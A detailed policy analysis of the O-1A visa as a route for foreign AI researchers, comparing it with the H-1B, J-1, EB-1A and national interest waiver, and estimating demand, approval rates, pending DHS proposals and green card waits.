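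Employers had other reasons to consider the O-1A in this period. Grode's *USCIS Issues O-1A and NIW Updates Following January 2022 Policy Guidance* lists the shortage of H-1B places, long delays at the Labor Department and layoffs at technology companies. In mid-2023, the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *O-1A Status* suggested the visa to employers whose candidates had just lost the H-1B lottery. But on the same day as the guidance, the government also added new fields to the STEM OPT extension (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent*, 2022). This let more graduates stay for three years without an O-1A, which would have reduced demand for it.

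Comparing STEM jobs with other jobs gives a rough estimate of the guidance's effect. STEM approvals rose by 1,020 in 2022, or 29 percent. Non-STEM approvals, which the new examples did not target, rose 21 percent. If STEM approvals had also grown by 21 percent, there would have been about 4,310, which is 260 fewer than USCIS approved. By this estimate, the guidance added around 260 approvals, or 1,020 if it caused the whole STEM increase. Neither figure is evidence that thousands of qualified scientists had been held back only by unclear rules.

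Petitions for the national interest waiver, which USCIS clarified at the same time, grew much faster, from 14,610 in 2021 to 39,810 in 2023, while the share approved fell from 86 to 80 percent. Unlike the O-1A, the waiver does not depend on an employer, so employers' reluctance may be limiting use of the O-1A as much as its extraordinary ability standard does. The waiver also leads to permanent residence and does not require extraordinary ability, which would make it more popular even if employers were not reluctant.

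The waiver's later record suggests that O-1A approval rates could fall if petitions surged. By the summer of 2025 USCIS was approving 36 percent of waiver petitions, and a year later the rate had recovered only to 55 percent. It is unclear from the published rates whether weaker applicants or stricter officers caused the fall.

### Set against the H-1B's 85,000 places

In 2023, USCIS approved one O-1A petition for every nine of the 85,000 places under the H-1B cap, and one O-1A petition for a STEM job for every 19. The gap in new workers is wider, because the O-1A figures include extensions while the capped places are all for new workers.

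If a tenth of the people who fill the 85,000 capped H-1B places could get an O-1A instead, USCIS would receive 8,500 more O-1A petitions a year, nearly doubling the total. A quarter would add 21,250 and triple it, but that is a generous guess, since many H-1B workers do ordinary programming.

If O-1A petitions grew every year as fast as they did in 2022, it would take about nine years to cover all 85,000 H-1B places. At the average growth rate between 2019 and 2023, 7 percent a year, it would take more than 30 years. The O-1A is therefore not a replacement for the H-1B for skilled workers in general. Long before it grew that large, it would have to admit people without extraordinary ability.

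### Set against new AI doctorates

The number of foreign AI researchers who finish doctorates each year depends on which degrees count. In 2024, American universities awarded 190 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 155 in data mining and machine learning to people on temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate*. The total of 345 is the narrowest count, because it leaves out everyone who wrote a machine-learning thesis for a degree in computer science.

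Adding all computer and information science, including interdisciplinary programs, brings the number to 1,958. This group is too broad because it includes people who work on databases or computer security. In an earlier survey year, 28 percent of North American computing doctorates were in AI or machine learning, according to Inside Higher Ed. That share of the 1,958 would be about 550 people, though the share has probably risen since. Some AI researchers also come from electrical and computer engineering, which had another 1,311 graduates on temporary visas.

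The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers American and Canadian departments annually, shows a similar pattern. Universities that responded awarded 1,909 computer science doctorates in 2024–25, including 962 to nonresidents and 410 to people of unknown residency. If the share of nonresidents was the same among the unknowns as among the rest, about 1,225 doctorates went to foreign students. The federal count for all computing is higher partly because not every department answers the survey.

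Nobody has measured how many of these graduates would meet the O-1A standard. The published appeals suggest that most new PhDs would struggle to meet it, so 10 to 25 percent seems a reasonable range to assume at graduation. After three years of work, when other researchers have had time to cite and use their results, 25 to 50 percent might qualify, though 75 percent would be very optimistic.

| Group and number per year | 10% qualify | 25% qualify | 50% qualify | 75% qualify |
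|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine-learning doctorates (345) | 35 | 86 | 173 | 259 |
| All computing doctorates (1,958) | 196 | 490 | 979 | 1,469 |
| Computing plus electrical and computer engineering (3,269) | 327 | 817 | 1,635 | 2,452 |
| Capped H-1B places (85,000) | 8,500 | 21,250 | 42,500 | 63,750 |

USCIS received 2,260 more O-1A petitions in 2022 than in 2021. That increase is larger than the 1,958 foreign nationals who earned computing doctorates in 2024, so the number of petitions is unlikely to stop AI PhDs from using the O-1A. The obstacle is the eligibility standard. If a quarter of the 1,958 qualify at graduation, about 1,470 need another way to stay, however quickly USCIS processes petitions.

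Time on OPT greatly changes this result. Suppose 25 percent of the class qualify at graduation and 50 percent do so three years later. About 490 people could go straight to an O-1A, and another 490 could get one after three years on OPT. Under the proposed OPT fees, those three years could cost $100,000 a person, or $49 million for the second group. If nobody paid, half as many people from the class would get an O-1A. Founders may need even longer. Neufeld points out that many can qualify only after their startup succeeds, but they need a visa to start it.

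According to the Computing Research Association, 62 percent of new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known in 2025 went to industry and 32 percent to academia. If foreign graduates make similar choices, about 1,200 of the 1,958 join companies and would face the H-1B lottery.

Demand for visas will probably peak in the next few years and then ease, because the large doctoral classes admitted in the early 2020s are finishing now and newer classes are smaller. Among departments that reported in both years, doctorates rose 14.4 percent in 2025 while new doctoral admissions fell 12.8 percent.

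These figures leave out researchers hired from abroad and research engineers with master's degrees. Departments that reported in both years awarded 27,515 computing master's degrees in 2025. If half went to foreign students and one in ten of those students eventually qualified, they would add about 1,400 petitions a year, more than the PhDs would generate if half of them qualified. The total would still be small compared with the H-1B.

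### Cost, officer time and extensions

Extensions add to the workload. A researcher who spends six years on an O-1A, with an initial three years and three one-year extensions, needs four petitions. If 979 people from each class did this, USCIS would eventually receive about 3,900 petitions a year from them, or 39 percent of all O-1A petitions in 2023. Extensions for a new project can last up to three years, which would halve the number of petitions.

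USCIS has been deciding about 31,200 O petitions a year, so an extra 979 would add 3 percent. Doubtful petitions take more work because an officer has to request more evidence and then read the reply. If all 979 were doubtful, officers would have to send 13 percent more requests than they do now, which looks manageable. Moving even a quarter of the H-1B lottery's winners to the O-1A would add 21,250 petitions, or 68 percent, and would need many more trained officers.

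Espinoza Jaen reports that USCIS already takes 14.5 months to finish 80 percent of O petitions under regular processing. That is longer than the first year of OPT, so a student who filed on graduation day could lose her permission to work before getting a decision. Employers can pay $2,965 for premium processing, which requires USCIS to act within 15 business days. USCIS may act by requesting more evidence, and the 15 days start again when it receives the reply. *USCIS Processing Delays in 2026*, by Boundless, a company that sells immigration services, reports delays in premium cases too.

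Cost is a minor obstacle for an AI company. Even with a $20,000 legal bill, a premium O-1A petition would come to about $23,000 before ordinary filing fees, less than a quarter of the proposed H-1B fee. The expense would be harder on a startup, especially if it had to pay again for each extension. Expert letters would also add work, since at six per petition, 979 petitions would require almost 5,900 letters a year, many of them from the same senior researchers.

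Officers' reaction to much wider use is the hardest thing to predict. Those 979 people would be nearly 30 percent of everyone, American or foreign, who earned a computing doctorate in 2024, but a tiny fraction of everyone who works in computing. An officer who compared them with all computer scientists could approve most of them under the present rules, but one who compared them only with other machine-learning researchers might refuse most of them.

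## Postdocs and researchers at universities and nonprofits

The H-1B restrictions affect companies more than universities and research nonprofits, which are exempt from the lottery and would not owe the proposed $103,265 fee. While the $100,000 payment applied, universities could bring in most postdocs on the J-1 instead. Few postdocs therefore need an O-1A to keep working at a university. The O-1A matters more to postdocs who cannot get an H-1B because of the J-1's two-year home-residence requirement, and to those who want to move to a company.

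### How universities choose between the J-1 and the H-1B

For a J-1, the university enrolls the postdoc in its own exchange program and provides a document to take to the consulate. An H-1B takes more paperwork, and its required minimum salary can be hard for a laboratory on a tight grant to pay.

| | J-1 research scholar | Cap-exempt H-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | The university, then a consulate | The Labor Department and USCIS, then a consulate if the person is abroad |
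| Typical wait | Weeks, plus the visa interview | Months, or 15 business days for USCIS to act if the university pays $2,965 |
| Maximum length | Five years | Six years, or longer with a green card case under way |
| Spouse's right to work | Can apply for permission on arrival | Usually none until the green card case is well advanced |
| Applying for a green card | Can make the next visa harder to get, and the two-year rule may block it | Allowed without risk to the visa |

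Five years is enough for most appointments. American institutions hosted 116,540 international scholars in 2024/25, and three-quarters had appointments of less than three years, according to the Institute of International Education's *2025 International Scholars Annual Data Release* (2026). That count includes visiting professors and people who came for a few weeks, so postdocs probably stay longer than the average scholar.

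The new four-year limit on stays could cut a five-year J-1 short. But the State Department has told universities that many J-1 visitors can still extend their stays through their exchange program instead of applying to DHS, according to the Alliance for International Exchange's *Alliance Commentary*. A postdoc may therefore have less trouble with the limit than a doctoral student on an F-1.

The H-1B is better for someone the university wants to keep. NAFSA notes that the J-1 research scholar category is closed to candidates for tenure-track jobs, so a department hiring a new professor normally uses the H-1B. Postdocs who expect to settle in the United States may also ask for an H-1B from the start, particularly if they were born in India or China and want to join the green card queue early. The J-1 may still suit them better if their spouse also wants to work.

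### How many foreign postdocs there are, and on which visas

American universities employed a record 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in 2024, and 58 percent of them (40,746) held temporary visas, according to NCSES's *Postdoctoral Appointments Rise While Graduate Enrollment Slows*. Few postdocs work in computing. NCSES's *Distribution of postdoctoral appointees across science, engineering, and health fields* lists 1,042 in computer and information sciences, up from 854 in 2017, and another 1,381 in electrical and computer engineering. Only 60 are listed under artificial intelligence and related topics, but that category leaves out most people who do AI research in computer science, statistics or biology departments.

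In 2023, 613 of the 987 computing postdocs (62 percent) were on temporary visas, according to NCSES. The same share of the 2024 total would be about 650. Federally funded research centers, which include the national laboratories, had another 96 in 2023, according to NCSES's *Field of research of postdocs at federally funded research and development centers*.

These surveys do not record which visa each person holds. More than 40 percent of postdocs in the country are citizens or permanent residents, so Neufeld's description of nearly all postdocs as J-1 holders cannot be right. That share looks too high even for foreign postdocs. CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel offices, found that 17 percent of the research scholars in its 2024–25 survey, a group that includes postdocs, had an H-1B. It applied that 17 percent to all postdocs and estimated that about 11,000 hold the visa, which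 would be more than a quarter of foreign postdocs. The true number may be lower, because the survey group also includes senior researchers, who are more likely to have moved to an H-1B.

Duke University's figures also suggest a mixture. Of its 1,787 international scholars in 2024–25, half were on a J-1, 19 percent on an H-1B and 12 percent on OPT, according to Duke Visa Services' *Open Doors International Scholars Survey 2024-2025*. Only 14 had an O-1, one for every 24 on an H-1B. The count includes faculty and doctors as well as postdocs, and only nine scholars were in computing, so it is a weak guide to AI laboratories. But it shows how little a large research university uses the O-1 when it can file for an H-1B at any time.

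Scholars on OPT are the most exposed to the proposed OPT fees, which would give universities a strong reason to put foreign researchers with new American PhDs on a J-1 or an H-1B as soon as they graduate.

### The two-year rule

Some J-1 holders must spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card. Congress wanted exchange visitors to take their skills home. The rule applies to researchers whose exchange the US government or their home government paid for, and to those whose home country has asked for people with their skills and is on a State Department list. It also applies to doctors who come for medical training, according to the State Department's *9 FAM 41.63 Notes*, part of its manual for consular officers.

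A salary from an ordinary federal research grant does not usually trigger the rule, because money a visitor receives through a university counts only if its purpose is to promote exchange. This matters in computing, where federal money was the main support for 44 percent of postdocs in 2023.

Clemens and colleagues write that the two-year home residency rule historically applied to most high-skilled J-1 visitors. Neufeld says it covers a minority of participants, but that figure is for the whole program, which includes au pairs and camp counselors. In December 2024 the State Department shortened the skills list, removing China and India among other countries. The rule no longer applies to people who came under an older list if their country has since been removed, unless they had government funding, according to Northeastern University's *212(e) Two-Year Home Residency Requirement*. A Chinese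 postdoc on a Chinese government scholarship must still go home or get a waiver, while a colleague paid by the American laboratory probably doesn't have to.

The simplest waiver starts with a statement from the home government that it does not object. This usually fails if the visitor has received more than $2,000 from the US government, according to Binghamton University's *Two-year home-country physical-presence requirement for J-1 Exchange Visitors*. A researcher can also ask a federal agency interested in his work to request a waiver, or show that he would face persecution at home or that his departure would cause exceptional hardship to an American spouse or child. The university cannot extend his J-1 once the waiver is approved, so a postdoc who gets one in his second year may lose three further years of J-1 status.

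The J-1 two-year home residency requirement blocks the H-1B but not the O-1. Researchers subject to it can still get any temporary visa outside a few barred categories, according to the University of Washington's *J-1 Two-Year Home Country Residence Requirement*. William & Mary's *Two Year Home Residency Requirement* says they cannot change status inside the United States, so they have to leave, get the new visa at a consulate and come back. *Understanding the Two-Year Home Residency Requirement and U.S. Visa Options*, a guide from the law firm Visaserve, describes a way around the restriction for people with extraordinary ability.

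A postdoc under the two-year rule who has a highly cited paper and an offer from an AI company can use the O-1A to take the job without a waiver or two years at home, which he could not do with an H-1B. The company petitions for him, and he flies home for the visa interview before returning to start work. If the consulate refuses the visa, he is stuck abroad, and someone from a country under the travel ban may be unable to use this route at all. His wife would lose her permission to work, because the spouses of O-1 holders do not have it. He would also still need a waiver or two years at home before he could get a green card, although he could build up the two years over several stays.

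It is unclear how many AI postdocs are in this position. Clemens and colleagues report that only about 6 percent of J-1 visitors moved to an H-1B between 2019 and 2023, and attribute the low share to the two-year rule. But many visitors come for a fixed project and never plan to stay, which would also keep the share low. If the rule was the main obstacle, the share should rise over the next few years because the skills list is now shorter.

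### What the $100,000 payment did to university hiring

While the payment applied, a university owed $100,000 to hire a professor from Zurich on a new H-1B but nothing to hire a postdoc from Zurich on a J-1. The Association of American Universities predicted in its lawsuit that members would have to "dramatically increase their labor costs" or hire fewer people, according to AIP. The 91 percent fall in petitions for workers abroad covers all employers, so it does not measure how universities responded.

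Cap-exempt employers brought 14,000 PhDs into the country on H-1Bs between 2017 and 2022, or about 2,300 a year. Making the payment for all of them would have cost about $230 million a year. Clemens and colleagues estimate that 29,000 people with PhDs arrive on J-1s each year, about twelve times as many, and none of them would have triggered the payment.

The effect probably fell mainly on faculty. More than 70 percent of the H-1B faculty in CUPA-HR's surveys were tenured or on the tenure track, and the J-1 can't be used for those positions. A computer science department that wanted a professor from abroad could pay the fee, try for an O-1A or choose someone already in the United States. An established scientist has a better chance of getting an O-1A than a new graduate does, so the O-1A was a more realistic substitute for faculty than for most company hires.

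Participation in the J-1 program fell in nearly every major category in 2025, according to the Alliance for International Exchange's *Recently released State Department data shows concerning dip in BridgeUSA participation*. The program might have grown if universities had moved many researchers to it, but the 2025 figures mostly reflect hiring before the payment began in late September.

### Which nonprofits are exempt

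A nonprofit outside a university can avoid the H-1B lottery if it has the right tax status and research is a fundamental part of its work. Until January 2025, research had to be the organization's main activity. A regulation that took effect that month allows it to be one of several fundamental activities, so a nonprofit that both studies AI systems and advises governments on them can qualify.

A nonprofit that designs tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and publishes the results has a good case for qualifying, but the case is weaker for one that mostly runs training courses, makes grants or lobbies. A company that does the same testing for profit cannot qualify, even if it is a public benefit corporation (a business with a social mission in its charter). USCIS assesses eligibility when the organization files a petition, so a small institute that has never sponsored anyone may not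 know whether it qualifies.

An institute that qualifies for the exemption has much less need for the O-1A. An exempt evaluator could hire the research engineer described earlier on an ordinary H-1B, without proving that her confidential work has been influential.

DHS's 2025 regulatory agenda listed a plan to revise which employers qualify for the exemption. A narrower definition would put independent institutes at more risk than universities, because Congress exempted universities by name but left more room to interpret what counts as a research organization.

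### Does the exemption keep researchers out of startups?

Neufeld's claim that universities have become a "default sanctuary" for foreign researchers is strongest for a postdoc who trained abroad. Suppose he has offers from a university and a startup in January. The university can get him an H-1B within weeks. Based on the 2026 numbers, the startup would have about a 60 percent chance in the March lottery if it offered him a wage at the second-lowest level, and he could not start until October even if he were selected. He might therefore take the university job even if he preferred the startup's work.

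A graduate of an American university has less reason to do so, because she can work for the startup on OPT while it enters her in the H-1B lottery. Data on new graduates show only a modest tilt toward universities. In 2024, 953 foreign nationals finished computing doctorates with firm plans to stay in the United States, according to NCSES's *Temporary visa holder research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. Of these, 506 (53 percent) were going to industry, 251 to postdocs, and 175 to other academic jobs.

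If the foreign graduates had gone to companies at the 62 percent rate that the Computing Research Association found for all new computing PhDs, about 85 more of them would have done so. The comparison is loose because the two surveys cover different years and departments. The 62 percent also includes foreign graduates, so the gap with Americans alone could be larger.

Some of the gap may exist because foreign students are more interested in academic careers, or more willing to accept a postdoc's salary for a chance at a professorship later. Fields also differ widely for reasons other than visas. In biology, 72 percent of the foreign graduates with firm plans in the US were going to postdocs, compared with 26 percent in computing, even though both groups faced the same H-1B rules. Research jobs usually require a postdoc in biology but not in computer science.

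Michael Roach and John Skrentny tried to separate the effects of preferences and visas in *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups* (2019). They surveyed doctoral students at leading American research universities and followed them into their first jobs. Foreign graduates applied to startups and received offers about as often as Americans did, but were only about half as likely to work at one. A lack of interest would not explain the gap, since people seldom apply for jobs they do not want. Foreign graduates may still have turned startups down for other reasons, such as a better salary elsewhere.

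That finding supports only part of Neufeld's argument. Foreign graduates who turn down startups may join large companies with experienced immigration lawyers rather than universities, so the exemption is not necessarily why startups lose them. The survey also predates the weighted lottery and the proposed fees, which would make a startup's offer riskier or more expensive.

A researcher with a university H-1B can take a second, part-time H-1B job at a company without going through the lottery, as long as the university job continues. This suits a scientist who wants to advise a startup, but not one who wants to run it full time.

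A postdoc who qualifies for the O-1A can leave the university entirely and join a startup as soon as they have the new status. The visa could therefore make researchers with strong records less dependent on exempt employers, and the proposed H-1B fee would give companies more reason to use it. Postdocs whose work has not yet had much influence would still have to choose between a safe university job and the lottery.

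## Whether an O-1A holder can stay for good

A researcher can live in the United States on an O-1A for decades, because Congress set no limit on renewals. But to get a green card, she needs a separate petition, usually an EB-1A or a national interest waiver, and then has to wait in the queue for her country of birth. Someone born in France could finish the process within the first three years on an O-1A, while someone born in India could need more than 20 renewals before getting a green card.

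### The O-1A and the H-1B compared

| | O-1A | H-1B |
|---|---|---|
| First stay | Up to three years | Up to three years |
| Renewal | One year for the same project, up to three for a new one, without limit | Three more years, then only with a green card case under way |
| New employer | New petition, and work starts after approval | New petition, and work can start when the employer files |
| Own company | The company can petition at any time | The company usually has to enter the lottery |
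| After losing a job | Up to 60 days to stay | Up to 60 days to stay |
| Spouse's work | Not allowed | Usually allowed once USCIS approves a green card petition |
| Seeking a green card | Allowed | Allowed |

The O-1A is better for someone with no green card case, because she can renew it after the sixth year, when an H-1B normally runs out. Once she has an approved green card petition and is waiting in a long queue, the H-1B is more convenient because USCIS usually extends it for three years at a time, while an O-1A holder continuing the same project has to renew every year.

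Changing jobs is slower on an O-1A. The new employer has to prove the researcher's extraordinary ability again and get another advisory opinion, and the researcher cannot start until USCIS approves the petition. Approval can take three weeks with premium processing and more than a year without it.

The O-1A is the better visa for founders who qualify. Boundless advertises that O-1 holders can work for themselves, though in practice the founder's own company has to petition for them. A new startup seeking an H-1B for its founder at a low salary would have had about a 37 percent chance in the 2026 lottery.

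Families do worse on the O-1A than on the H-1B. O-1A holders' spouses cannot work, according to Legal Services Incorporated's *Can I bring my family to the U.S. on my O-1 visa?* (2020), and Duke University's *Required Activities For Maintaining Status* says they cannot stay in the country if the O-1 holder leaves for a long period. If an H-1B worker switches to an O-1A while waiting for a green card, her husband could therefore lose his job. His job is less secure than it was even if she keeps the H-1B, because in October 2026 DHS finalized a rule ending automatic renewal of these spouses' work permits, according to IANS's *US moves to end H-1B extension 'deference'* (2026). A husband whose permit expires before USCIS renews it now has to stop working.

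MyAttorneyUSA notes that the law allows O-1 holders "dual intent", meaning they can hold a temporary visa while openly seeking permanent residence. USCIS cannot refuse a researcher's O-1A renewal just because she has applied for a green card. Students and J-1 scholars, by contrast, generally have to show that they plan to go home.

### Two proposals that would make the stay less secure

When an employer asks to extend a worker's stay on the same facts, USCIS officers generally defer to the earlier approval. They can depart from it if they find a material error, a material change or new information. On October 14, 2026, DHS proposed to end this practice, according to NoticeWatch's *Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility* (2026). DHS argues that the law requires applicants to prove their eligibility, but that deference in effect makes the officer justify a refusal.

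The proposal also covers the O-1, although news reports concentrated on the H-1B and L-1 visas. It applies to extensions that employers request on Form I-129, which O-1 employers use, and USCIS lists the deference regulation in the part of its policy manual on O visas.

USCIS introduced deference to its earlier eligibility decisions in 2004, dropped it in October 2017 and restored it on April 27, 2021, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS places increased scrutiny on H-1B visa renewals*. DHS wrote it into regulation in December 2024. The US Chamber of Commerce opposes the new proposal to remove it. In *Comment on NPRM Removing Deference to Prior USCIS Determinations of Eligibility*, Shen (2026), the Chamber's vice president for immigration policy, points out that the denial rate for H-1B extensions and job changes rose from 5 percent in fiscal year 2017 to 12 percent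 in the next two years. It was down to 2 percent in 2021. Officers also requested more evidence in about 40 percent of H-1B cases in 2019, up from 21 percent two years earlier.

Shen attributes the whole pattern to deference, but USCIS restored deference almost seven months into fiscal year 2021, so something else must have lowered denials for much of that year. DHS's own analysis found no statistically significant change in denials and a rise of only 2.9 percentage points in requests for evidence, relative to a comparison group. The true effect on H-1B workers is probably between these two accounts.

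The effect on O-1A holders could be larger. An officer reviewing an H-1B petition mostly checks whether the job needs a degree and whether the worker has one, and neither fact is likely to change between petitions. An officer reviewing an O-1A petition has to decide whether someone is at the top of a field, and two officers can disagree about that after reading the same file. A researcher who published influential papers as a student and then spent three years on confidential work at an AI company would be especially at risk of a denial, since an officer reviewing the case afresh might see no recent acclaim.

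Frequent renewals increase the risk of a refusal. A researcher who stays ten years on an O-1A for the same project needs seven one-year extensions after the first three years. If USCIS refused 2 percent of extensions, as it did for the H-1B in 2021, she would have an 87 percent chance of approval for all seven. If it refused 12 percent, her chance would be 41 percent. With three-year extensions for new projects, she would need only three extensions, and her chances at those refusal rates would be 94 and 68 percent. These figures treat each decision as independent, which is too pessimistic for people with very strong records and too optimistic for people with weak ones.

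A second proposal, published on September 11, 2026, would end the grace period after a job loss. At present, a worker who loses a job can stay for up to 60 days or until the approved stay ends, whichever comes first, but cannot work during that time and can use the grace period only once in each approved stay. The proposal covers the O-1, the H-1B and several other visas (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*). Workers would generally have to leave as soon as the job ended, and the government could begin removing those who stayed, according to *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026).

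DHS argues that the grace period "disconnects" a worker's status from the job that justified it, as quoted in IANS's *US proposes end to H-1B job-loss grace* (2026). Shen replies that the 60 days let American employers hire people whom the government has already vetted. For an O-1A holder, 60 days is already tight, because a new employer has to collect expert letters and an advisory opinion before it can file. Without the grace period, the new employer would need to file before her last day at the old job. That might be possible if she planned the move, but rarely after a sudden layoff or a startup's collapse.

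Neither proposal is in force. The public comment periods closed in November 2026, and DHS would have to publish final rules before O-1A holders lost either protection.

### Why an O-1A holder can fail the EB-1A test

The EB-1A green card has almost the same two-stage test as the O-1A. Its first stage lists ten kinds of evidence instead of eight, but the extra two concern the arts and are of little use to an AI researcher. In the second stage, the officer again judges the whole record. USCIS calls this the "final merits determination", and Fennemore's *Mukherji v. Miller Raises New Questions* (2026) describes it as the bigger-picture step.

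An earlier O-1A approval does not bind the officer who decides the EB-1A. The postdoc described earlier, with a paper cited 1,200 times, might win an O-1A because his articles, reviewing and contribution convince an officer that he is exceptional. A different officer could accept the same three kinds of evidence for the EB-1A and still refuse him, on the grounds that most successful postdocs publish and review. The appeals office did much the same in May 2026 to the machine-learning scientist with 3,119 citations.

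In January 2026, in *Mukherji v. Miller*, federal judge Joseph Bataillon in Nebraska ruled that the final merits stage was unlawful because it conflicted with the statute and regulations, and because USCIS had adopted it without the required public notice and comment. USCIS had accepted that Anahita Mukherji, an Indian journalist, had five of the ten kinds of evidence, but refused her petition because much of her acclaim dated from before 2016. Bataillon ordered USCIS to approve it. He relied on *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision under which judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies (Mehta 2026, *Federal Court Relies on Loper Bright to Overturn EB-1 Denial*). The same court had reversed a refusal for an outstanding researcher in *Scripps v. Jaddou* in 2023, but *Mukherji* was the first federal decision to find that USCIS had not lawfully adopted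 the final merits stage, according to Klasko's *A changing landscape for extraordinary ability*.

The ruling has helped few people besides Mukherji. Espinoza Jaen reports in *Nebraska Federal Court Challenges USCIS’s “Final Merits” Requirement in EB‑1A Case* that the government appealed but withdrew the appeal on June 10, 2026. The withdrawal meant USCIS had to approve her petition, but it also prevented an appeals court from setting a precedent that would bind other judges. USCIS still applies the final merits stage to everyone else. A refused researcher can cite the case in her own lawsuit, though Mukherji's took 16 months to reach a ruling. USCIS could put the final merits stage through notice and comment, which would answer the objection to how it was adopted but not the objection that it conflicts with the statute.

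Researchers have two other ways into the skill-based queues without the Labor Department's test of the job market. One is the EB-1B, which lets an employer petition for someone with international recognition in an academic field and at least three years of research or teaching (Mehta and Paszko, 2023, *On the Importance of Scripps v. Jaddou*). This is often a better fit for a scientist at a large AI company, and it leads to the same queue as the EB-1A.

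The other is the national interest waiver, which does not require her to be at the top of her field. Since a 2016 appeals decision, *Matter of Dhanasar*, USCIS has considered whether her proposed work has substantial merit and national importance and whether she is well placed to carry it out. It then weighs whether the country would benefit from waiving the job offer requirement. The research engineer who tests AI models for cyberattack abilities could make a good case even though she has published little. But the waiver puts her in the EB-2 queue, which is much slower for people born in India or China.

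### The fall in EB-1A approvals

USCIS denied about a quarter of EB-1A petitions in late 2024 and more than two-thirds in the spring of 2026. Espinoza Jaen gives the approval rates by quarter.

| Decisions made in | O-1 | EB-1A | National interest waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 94.4% | 74.7% | 62.7% |
| January to March 2025 | 94.6% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| April to June 2025 | 93.8% | 66.5% | 54.0% |
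| July to September 2025 | 92.7% | 53.4% | 35.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 91.0% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| January to March 2026 | 91.2% | 41.8% | 48.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 91.0% | 32.2% | 55.3% |

The Washington Post investigated the decline in November 2026, and *Denials Explode for Melania’s ‘Einstein Visa’ Under Trump* (Neal, 2026) summarizes its findings. Lawyers told the newspaper that officers increasingly apply their own idea of exceptional talent to applicants who have passed the first stage, and some law firms have stopped taking EB-1A cases. James Hollis, a lawyer in Memphis, described the refusal of a technology entrepreneur who had raised more than $60 million, sold businesses and appeared in 20 news stories. The analytics firm Lawfully projected that the approval rate would fall again, to about 27 percent, between July and September 2026.

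The Post could not establish that the administration had told officers to be stricter, and noted that weaker petitions and a staff shortage could also have contributed. Neal asked the White House, DHS and USCIS for comment, but the article includes no reply from any of them.

Weaker petitions are a plausible cause because anyone can file an EB-1A without an employer, and companies that build up clients' profiles for the O-1 can sell the same service to green card applicants. But weaker petitions don't easily explain why USCIS approved only about 5,200 EB-1A petitions in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, down from almost 8,900 in the same months two years earlier. If weak petitions had been added to the usual number of good ones, and officers had applied the old standard to them all, approvals would have stayed near 8,900.

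The explanation could still hold if there was a staff shortage. At an average approval rate of about 40 percent, 5,200 approvals imply roughly 13,000 decisions. If the rate two years earlier was 75 percent, the 8,900 approvals then imply about 12,000. So officers seem to have decided a similar number of cases in both periods. If they could not keep up with a flood of weak petitions, some good ones may still be waiting. But applicants can pay for premium processing, and those with strong cases and good lawyers often do, so many of the best petitions have probably been decided.

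The other two columns in the table offer limited evidence about why the EB-1A rate fell. If officers had raised the standard for extraordinary ability everywhere, the O-1 rate should have fallen further than it did. It may have fallen less because employers and their lawyers screen out weak candidates, or because officers are stricter about permanent residence than about a temporary stay. The waiver's rate fell even faster than the EB-1A's in 2025 and then recovered. Some applicants may have given up on the waiver and tried the EB-1A instead, which would raise the waiver's rate and lower the EB-1A's. But that can't explain how the EB-1A decline began, because the waiver's rate was still high in early 2025.

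Stricter officers therefore probably account for much of the fall, with weak filings making it worse. USCIS could settle the question by publishing how many refused applicants had passed the first stage and how approval rates differ by filing date. If most of the new refusals came at the final merits stage and went to people with records like those USCIS approved in 2024, that would show that officers had become stricter.

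### The wait after approval

Each month the State Department publishes the Visa Bulletin, which sets a cutoff date for every category and country of birth. The government can issue a green card only to someone whose priority date, which marks their place in the queue, is earlier than the cutoff. For an EB-1A or waiver applicant, the priority date is normally the day the petition was filed.

The table uses the November 2026 dates from NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates*. India's dates did not change in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). The last column estimates the wait for a researcher who files in December 2026. It assumes each cutoff keeps moving as fast as it has since December 2025, and the dates for that month come from UT Southwestern's *December 2025 Visa Bulletin*.

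| Born in | Category | Cutoff date | Time already waited by people at the front | Estimated wait for a new petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | EB-1 | None | None | None |
| France | EB-2 | April 1, 2025 | 1 year 8 months | About 1 year |
| China | EB-1 | August 1, 2023 | 3 years 4 months | About 6 years |
| China | EB-2 | October 1, 2021 | 5 years 2 months | 15 to 16 years |
| India | EB-1 | February 1, 2023 | 3 years 10 months | About 4 years |
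| India | EB-2 | November 1, 2013 | 13 years 1 month | About 28 years |

For example, India's EB-1 cutoff moved forward ten and a half months in the past year. At that speed, it would take a little over four years to move the remaining 46 months to December 2026.

One year is a short period to base a forecast on, and the cutoff dates can move backward. India's EB-1 cutoff went back four months in June 2026 and another two in July, then moved forward again. The government ran out of EB-2 cards for India in the summer. French researchers had no EB-2 queue in July, according to UT Southwestern's *July 2026 Visa Bulletin*, but had one by November. The apparent advantage of Indian over Chinese applicants in EB-1 could easily disappear. A prudent researcher from either country would plan for a wait of anywhere from three to eight years.

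The 28-year estimate for Indian EB-2 applicants is almost certainly too low. Neufeld expects a wait of over 100 years, because far more people have joined the queue since 2013 than the cutoff date has passed so far, and the date moves more slowly through years when many people joined. Nobody can know the actual wait, because some of those people will leave the queue by moving abroad, marrying an American or qualifying for EB-1. The difference between 28 and 100 years hardly matters to someone starting a career now.

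An Indian researcher can improve her place in the green card queue by filing for the waiver early. If USCIS approves it, she can generally keep that priority date when she later qualifies under EB-1. For example, if she files for the waiver in December 2026 and her EB-1A petition is approved in 2030, she joins the EB-1 queue as if she had been in it since 2026, and might get her green card within months.

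She may also be able to stop relying on the O-1A before the green card arrives. The bulletin has a second, later set of dates for submitting the final application, which applies only in months when USCIS agrees to use it. USCIS did so in October and November 2026, but not in August or September. In November, the EB-1 filing date for both India and China was July 1, 2024, at least 11 months later than the cutoff. After she applies, she and her husband can get work permits that are not tied to her employer.

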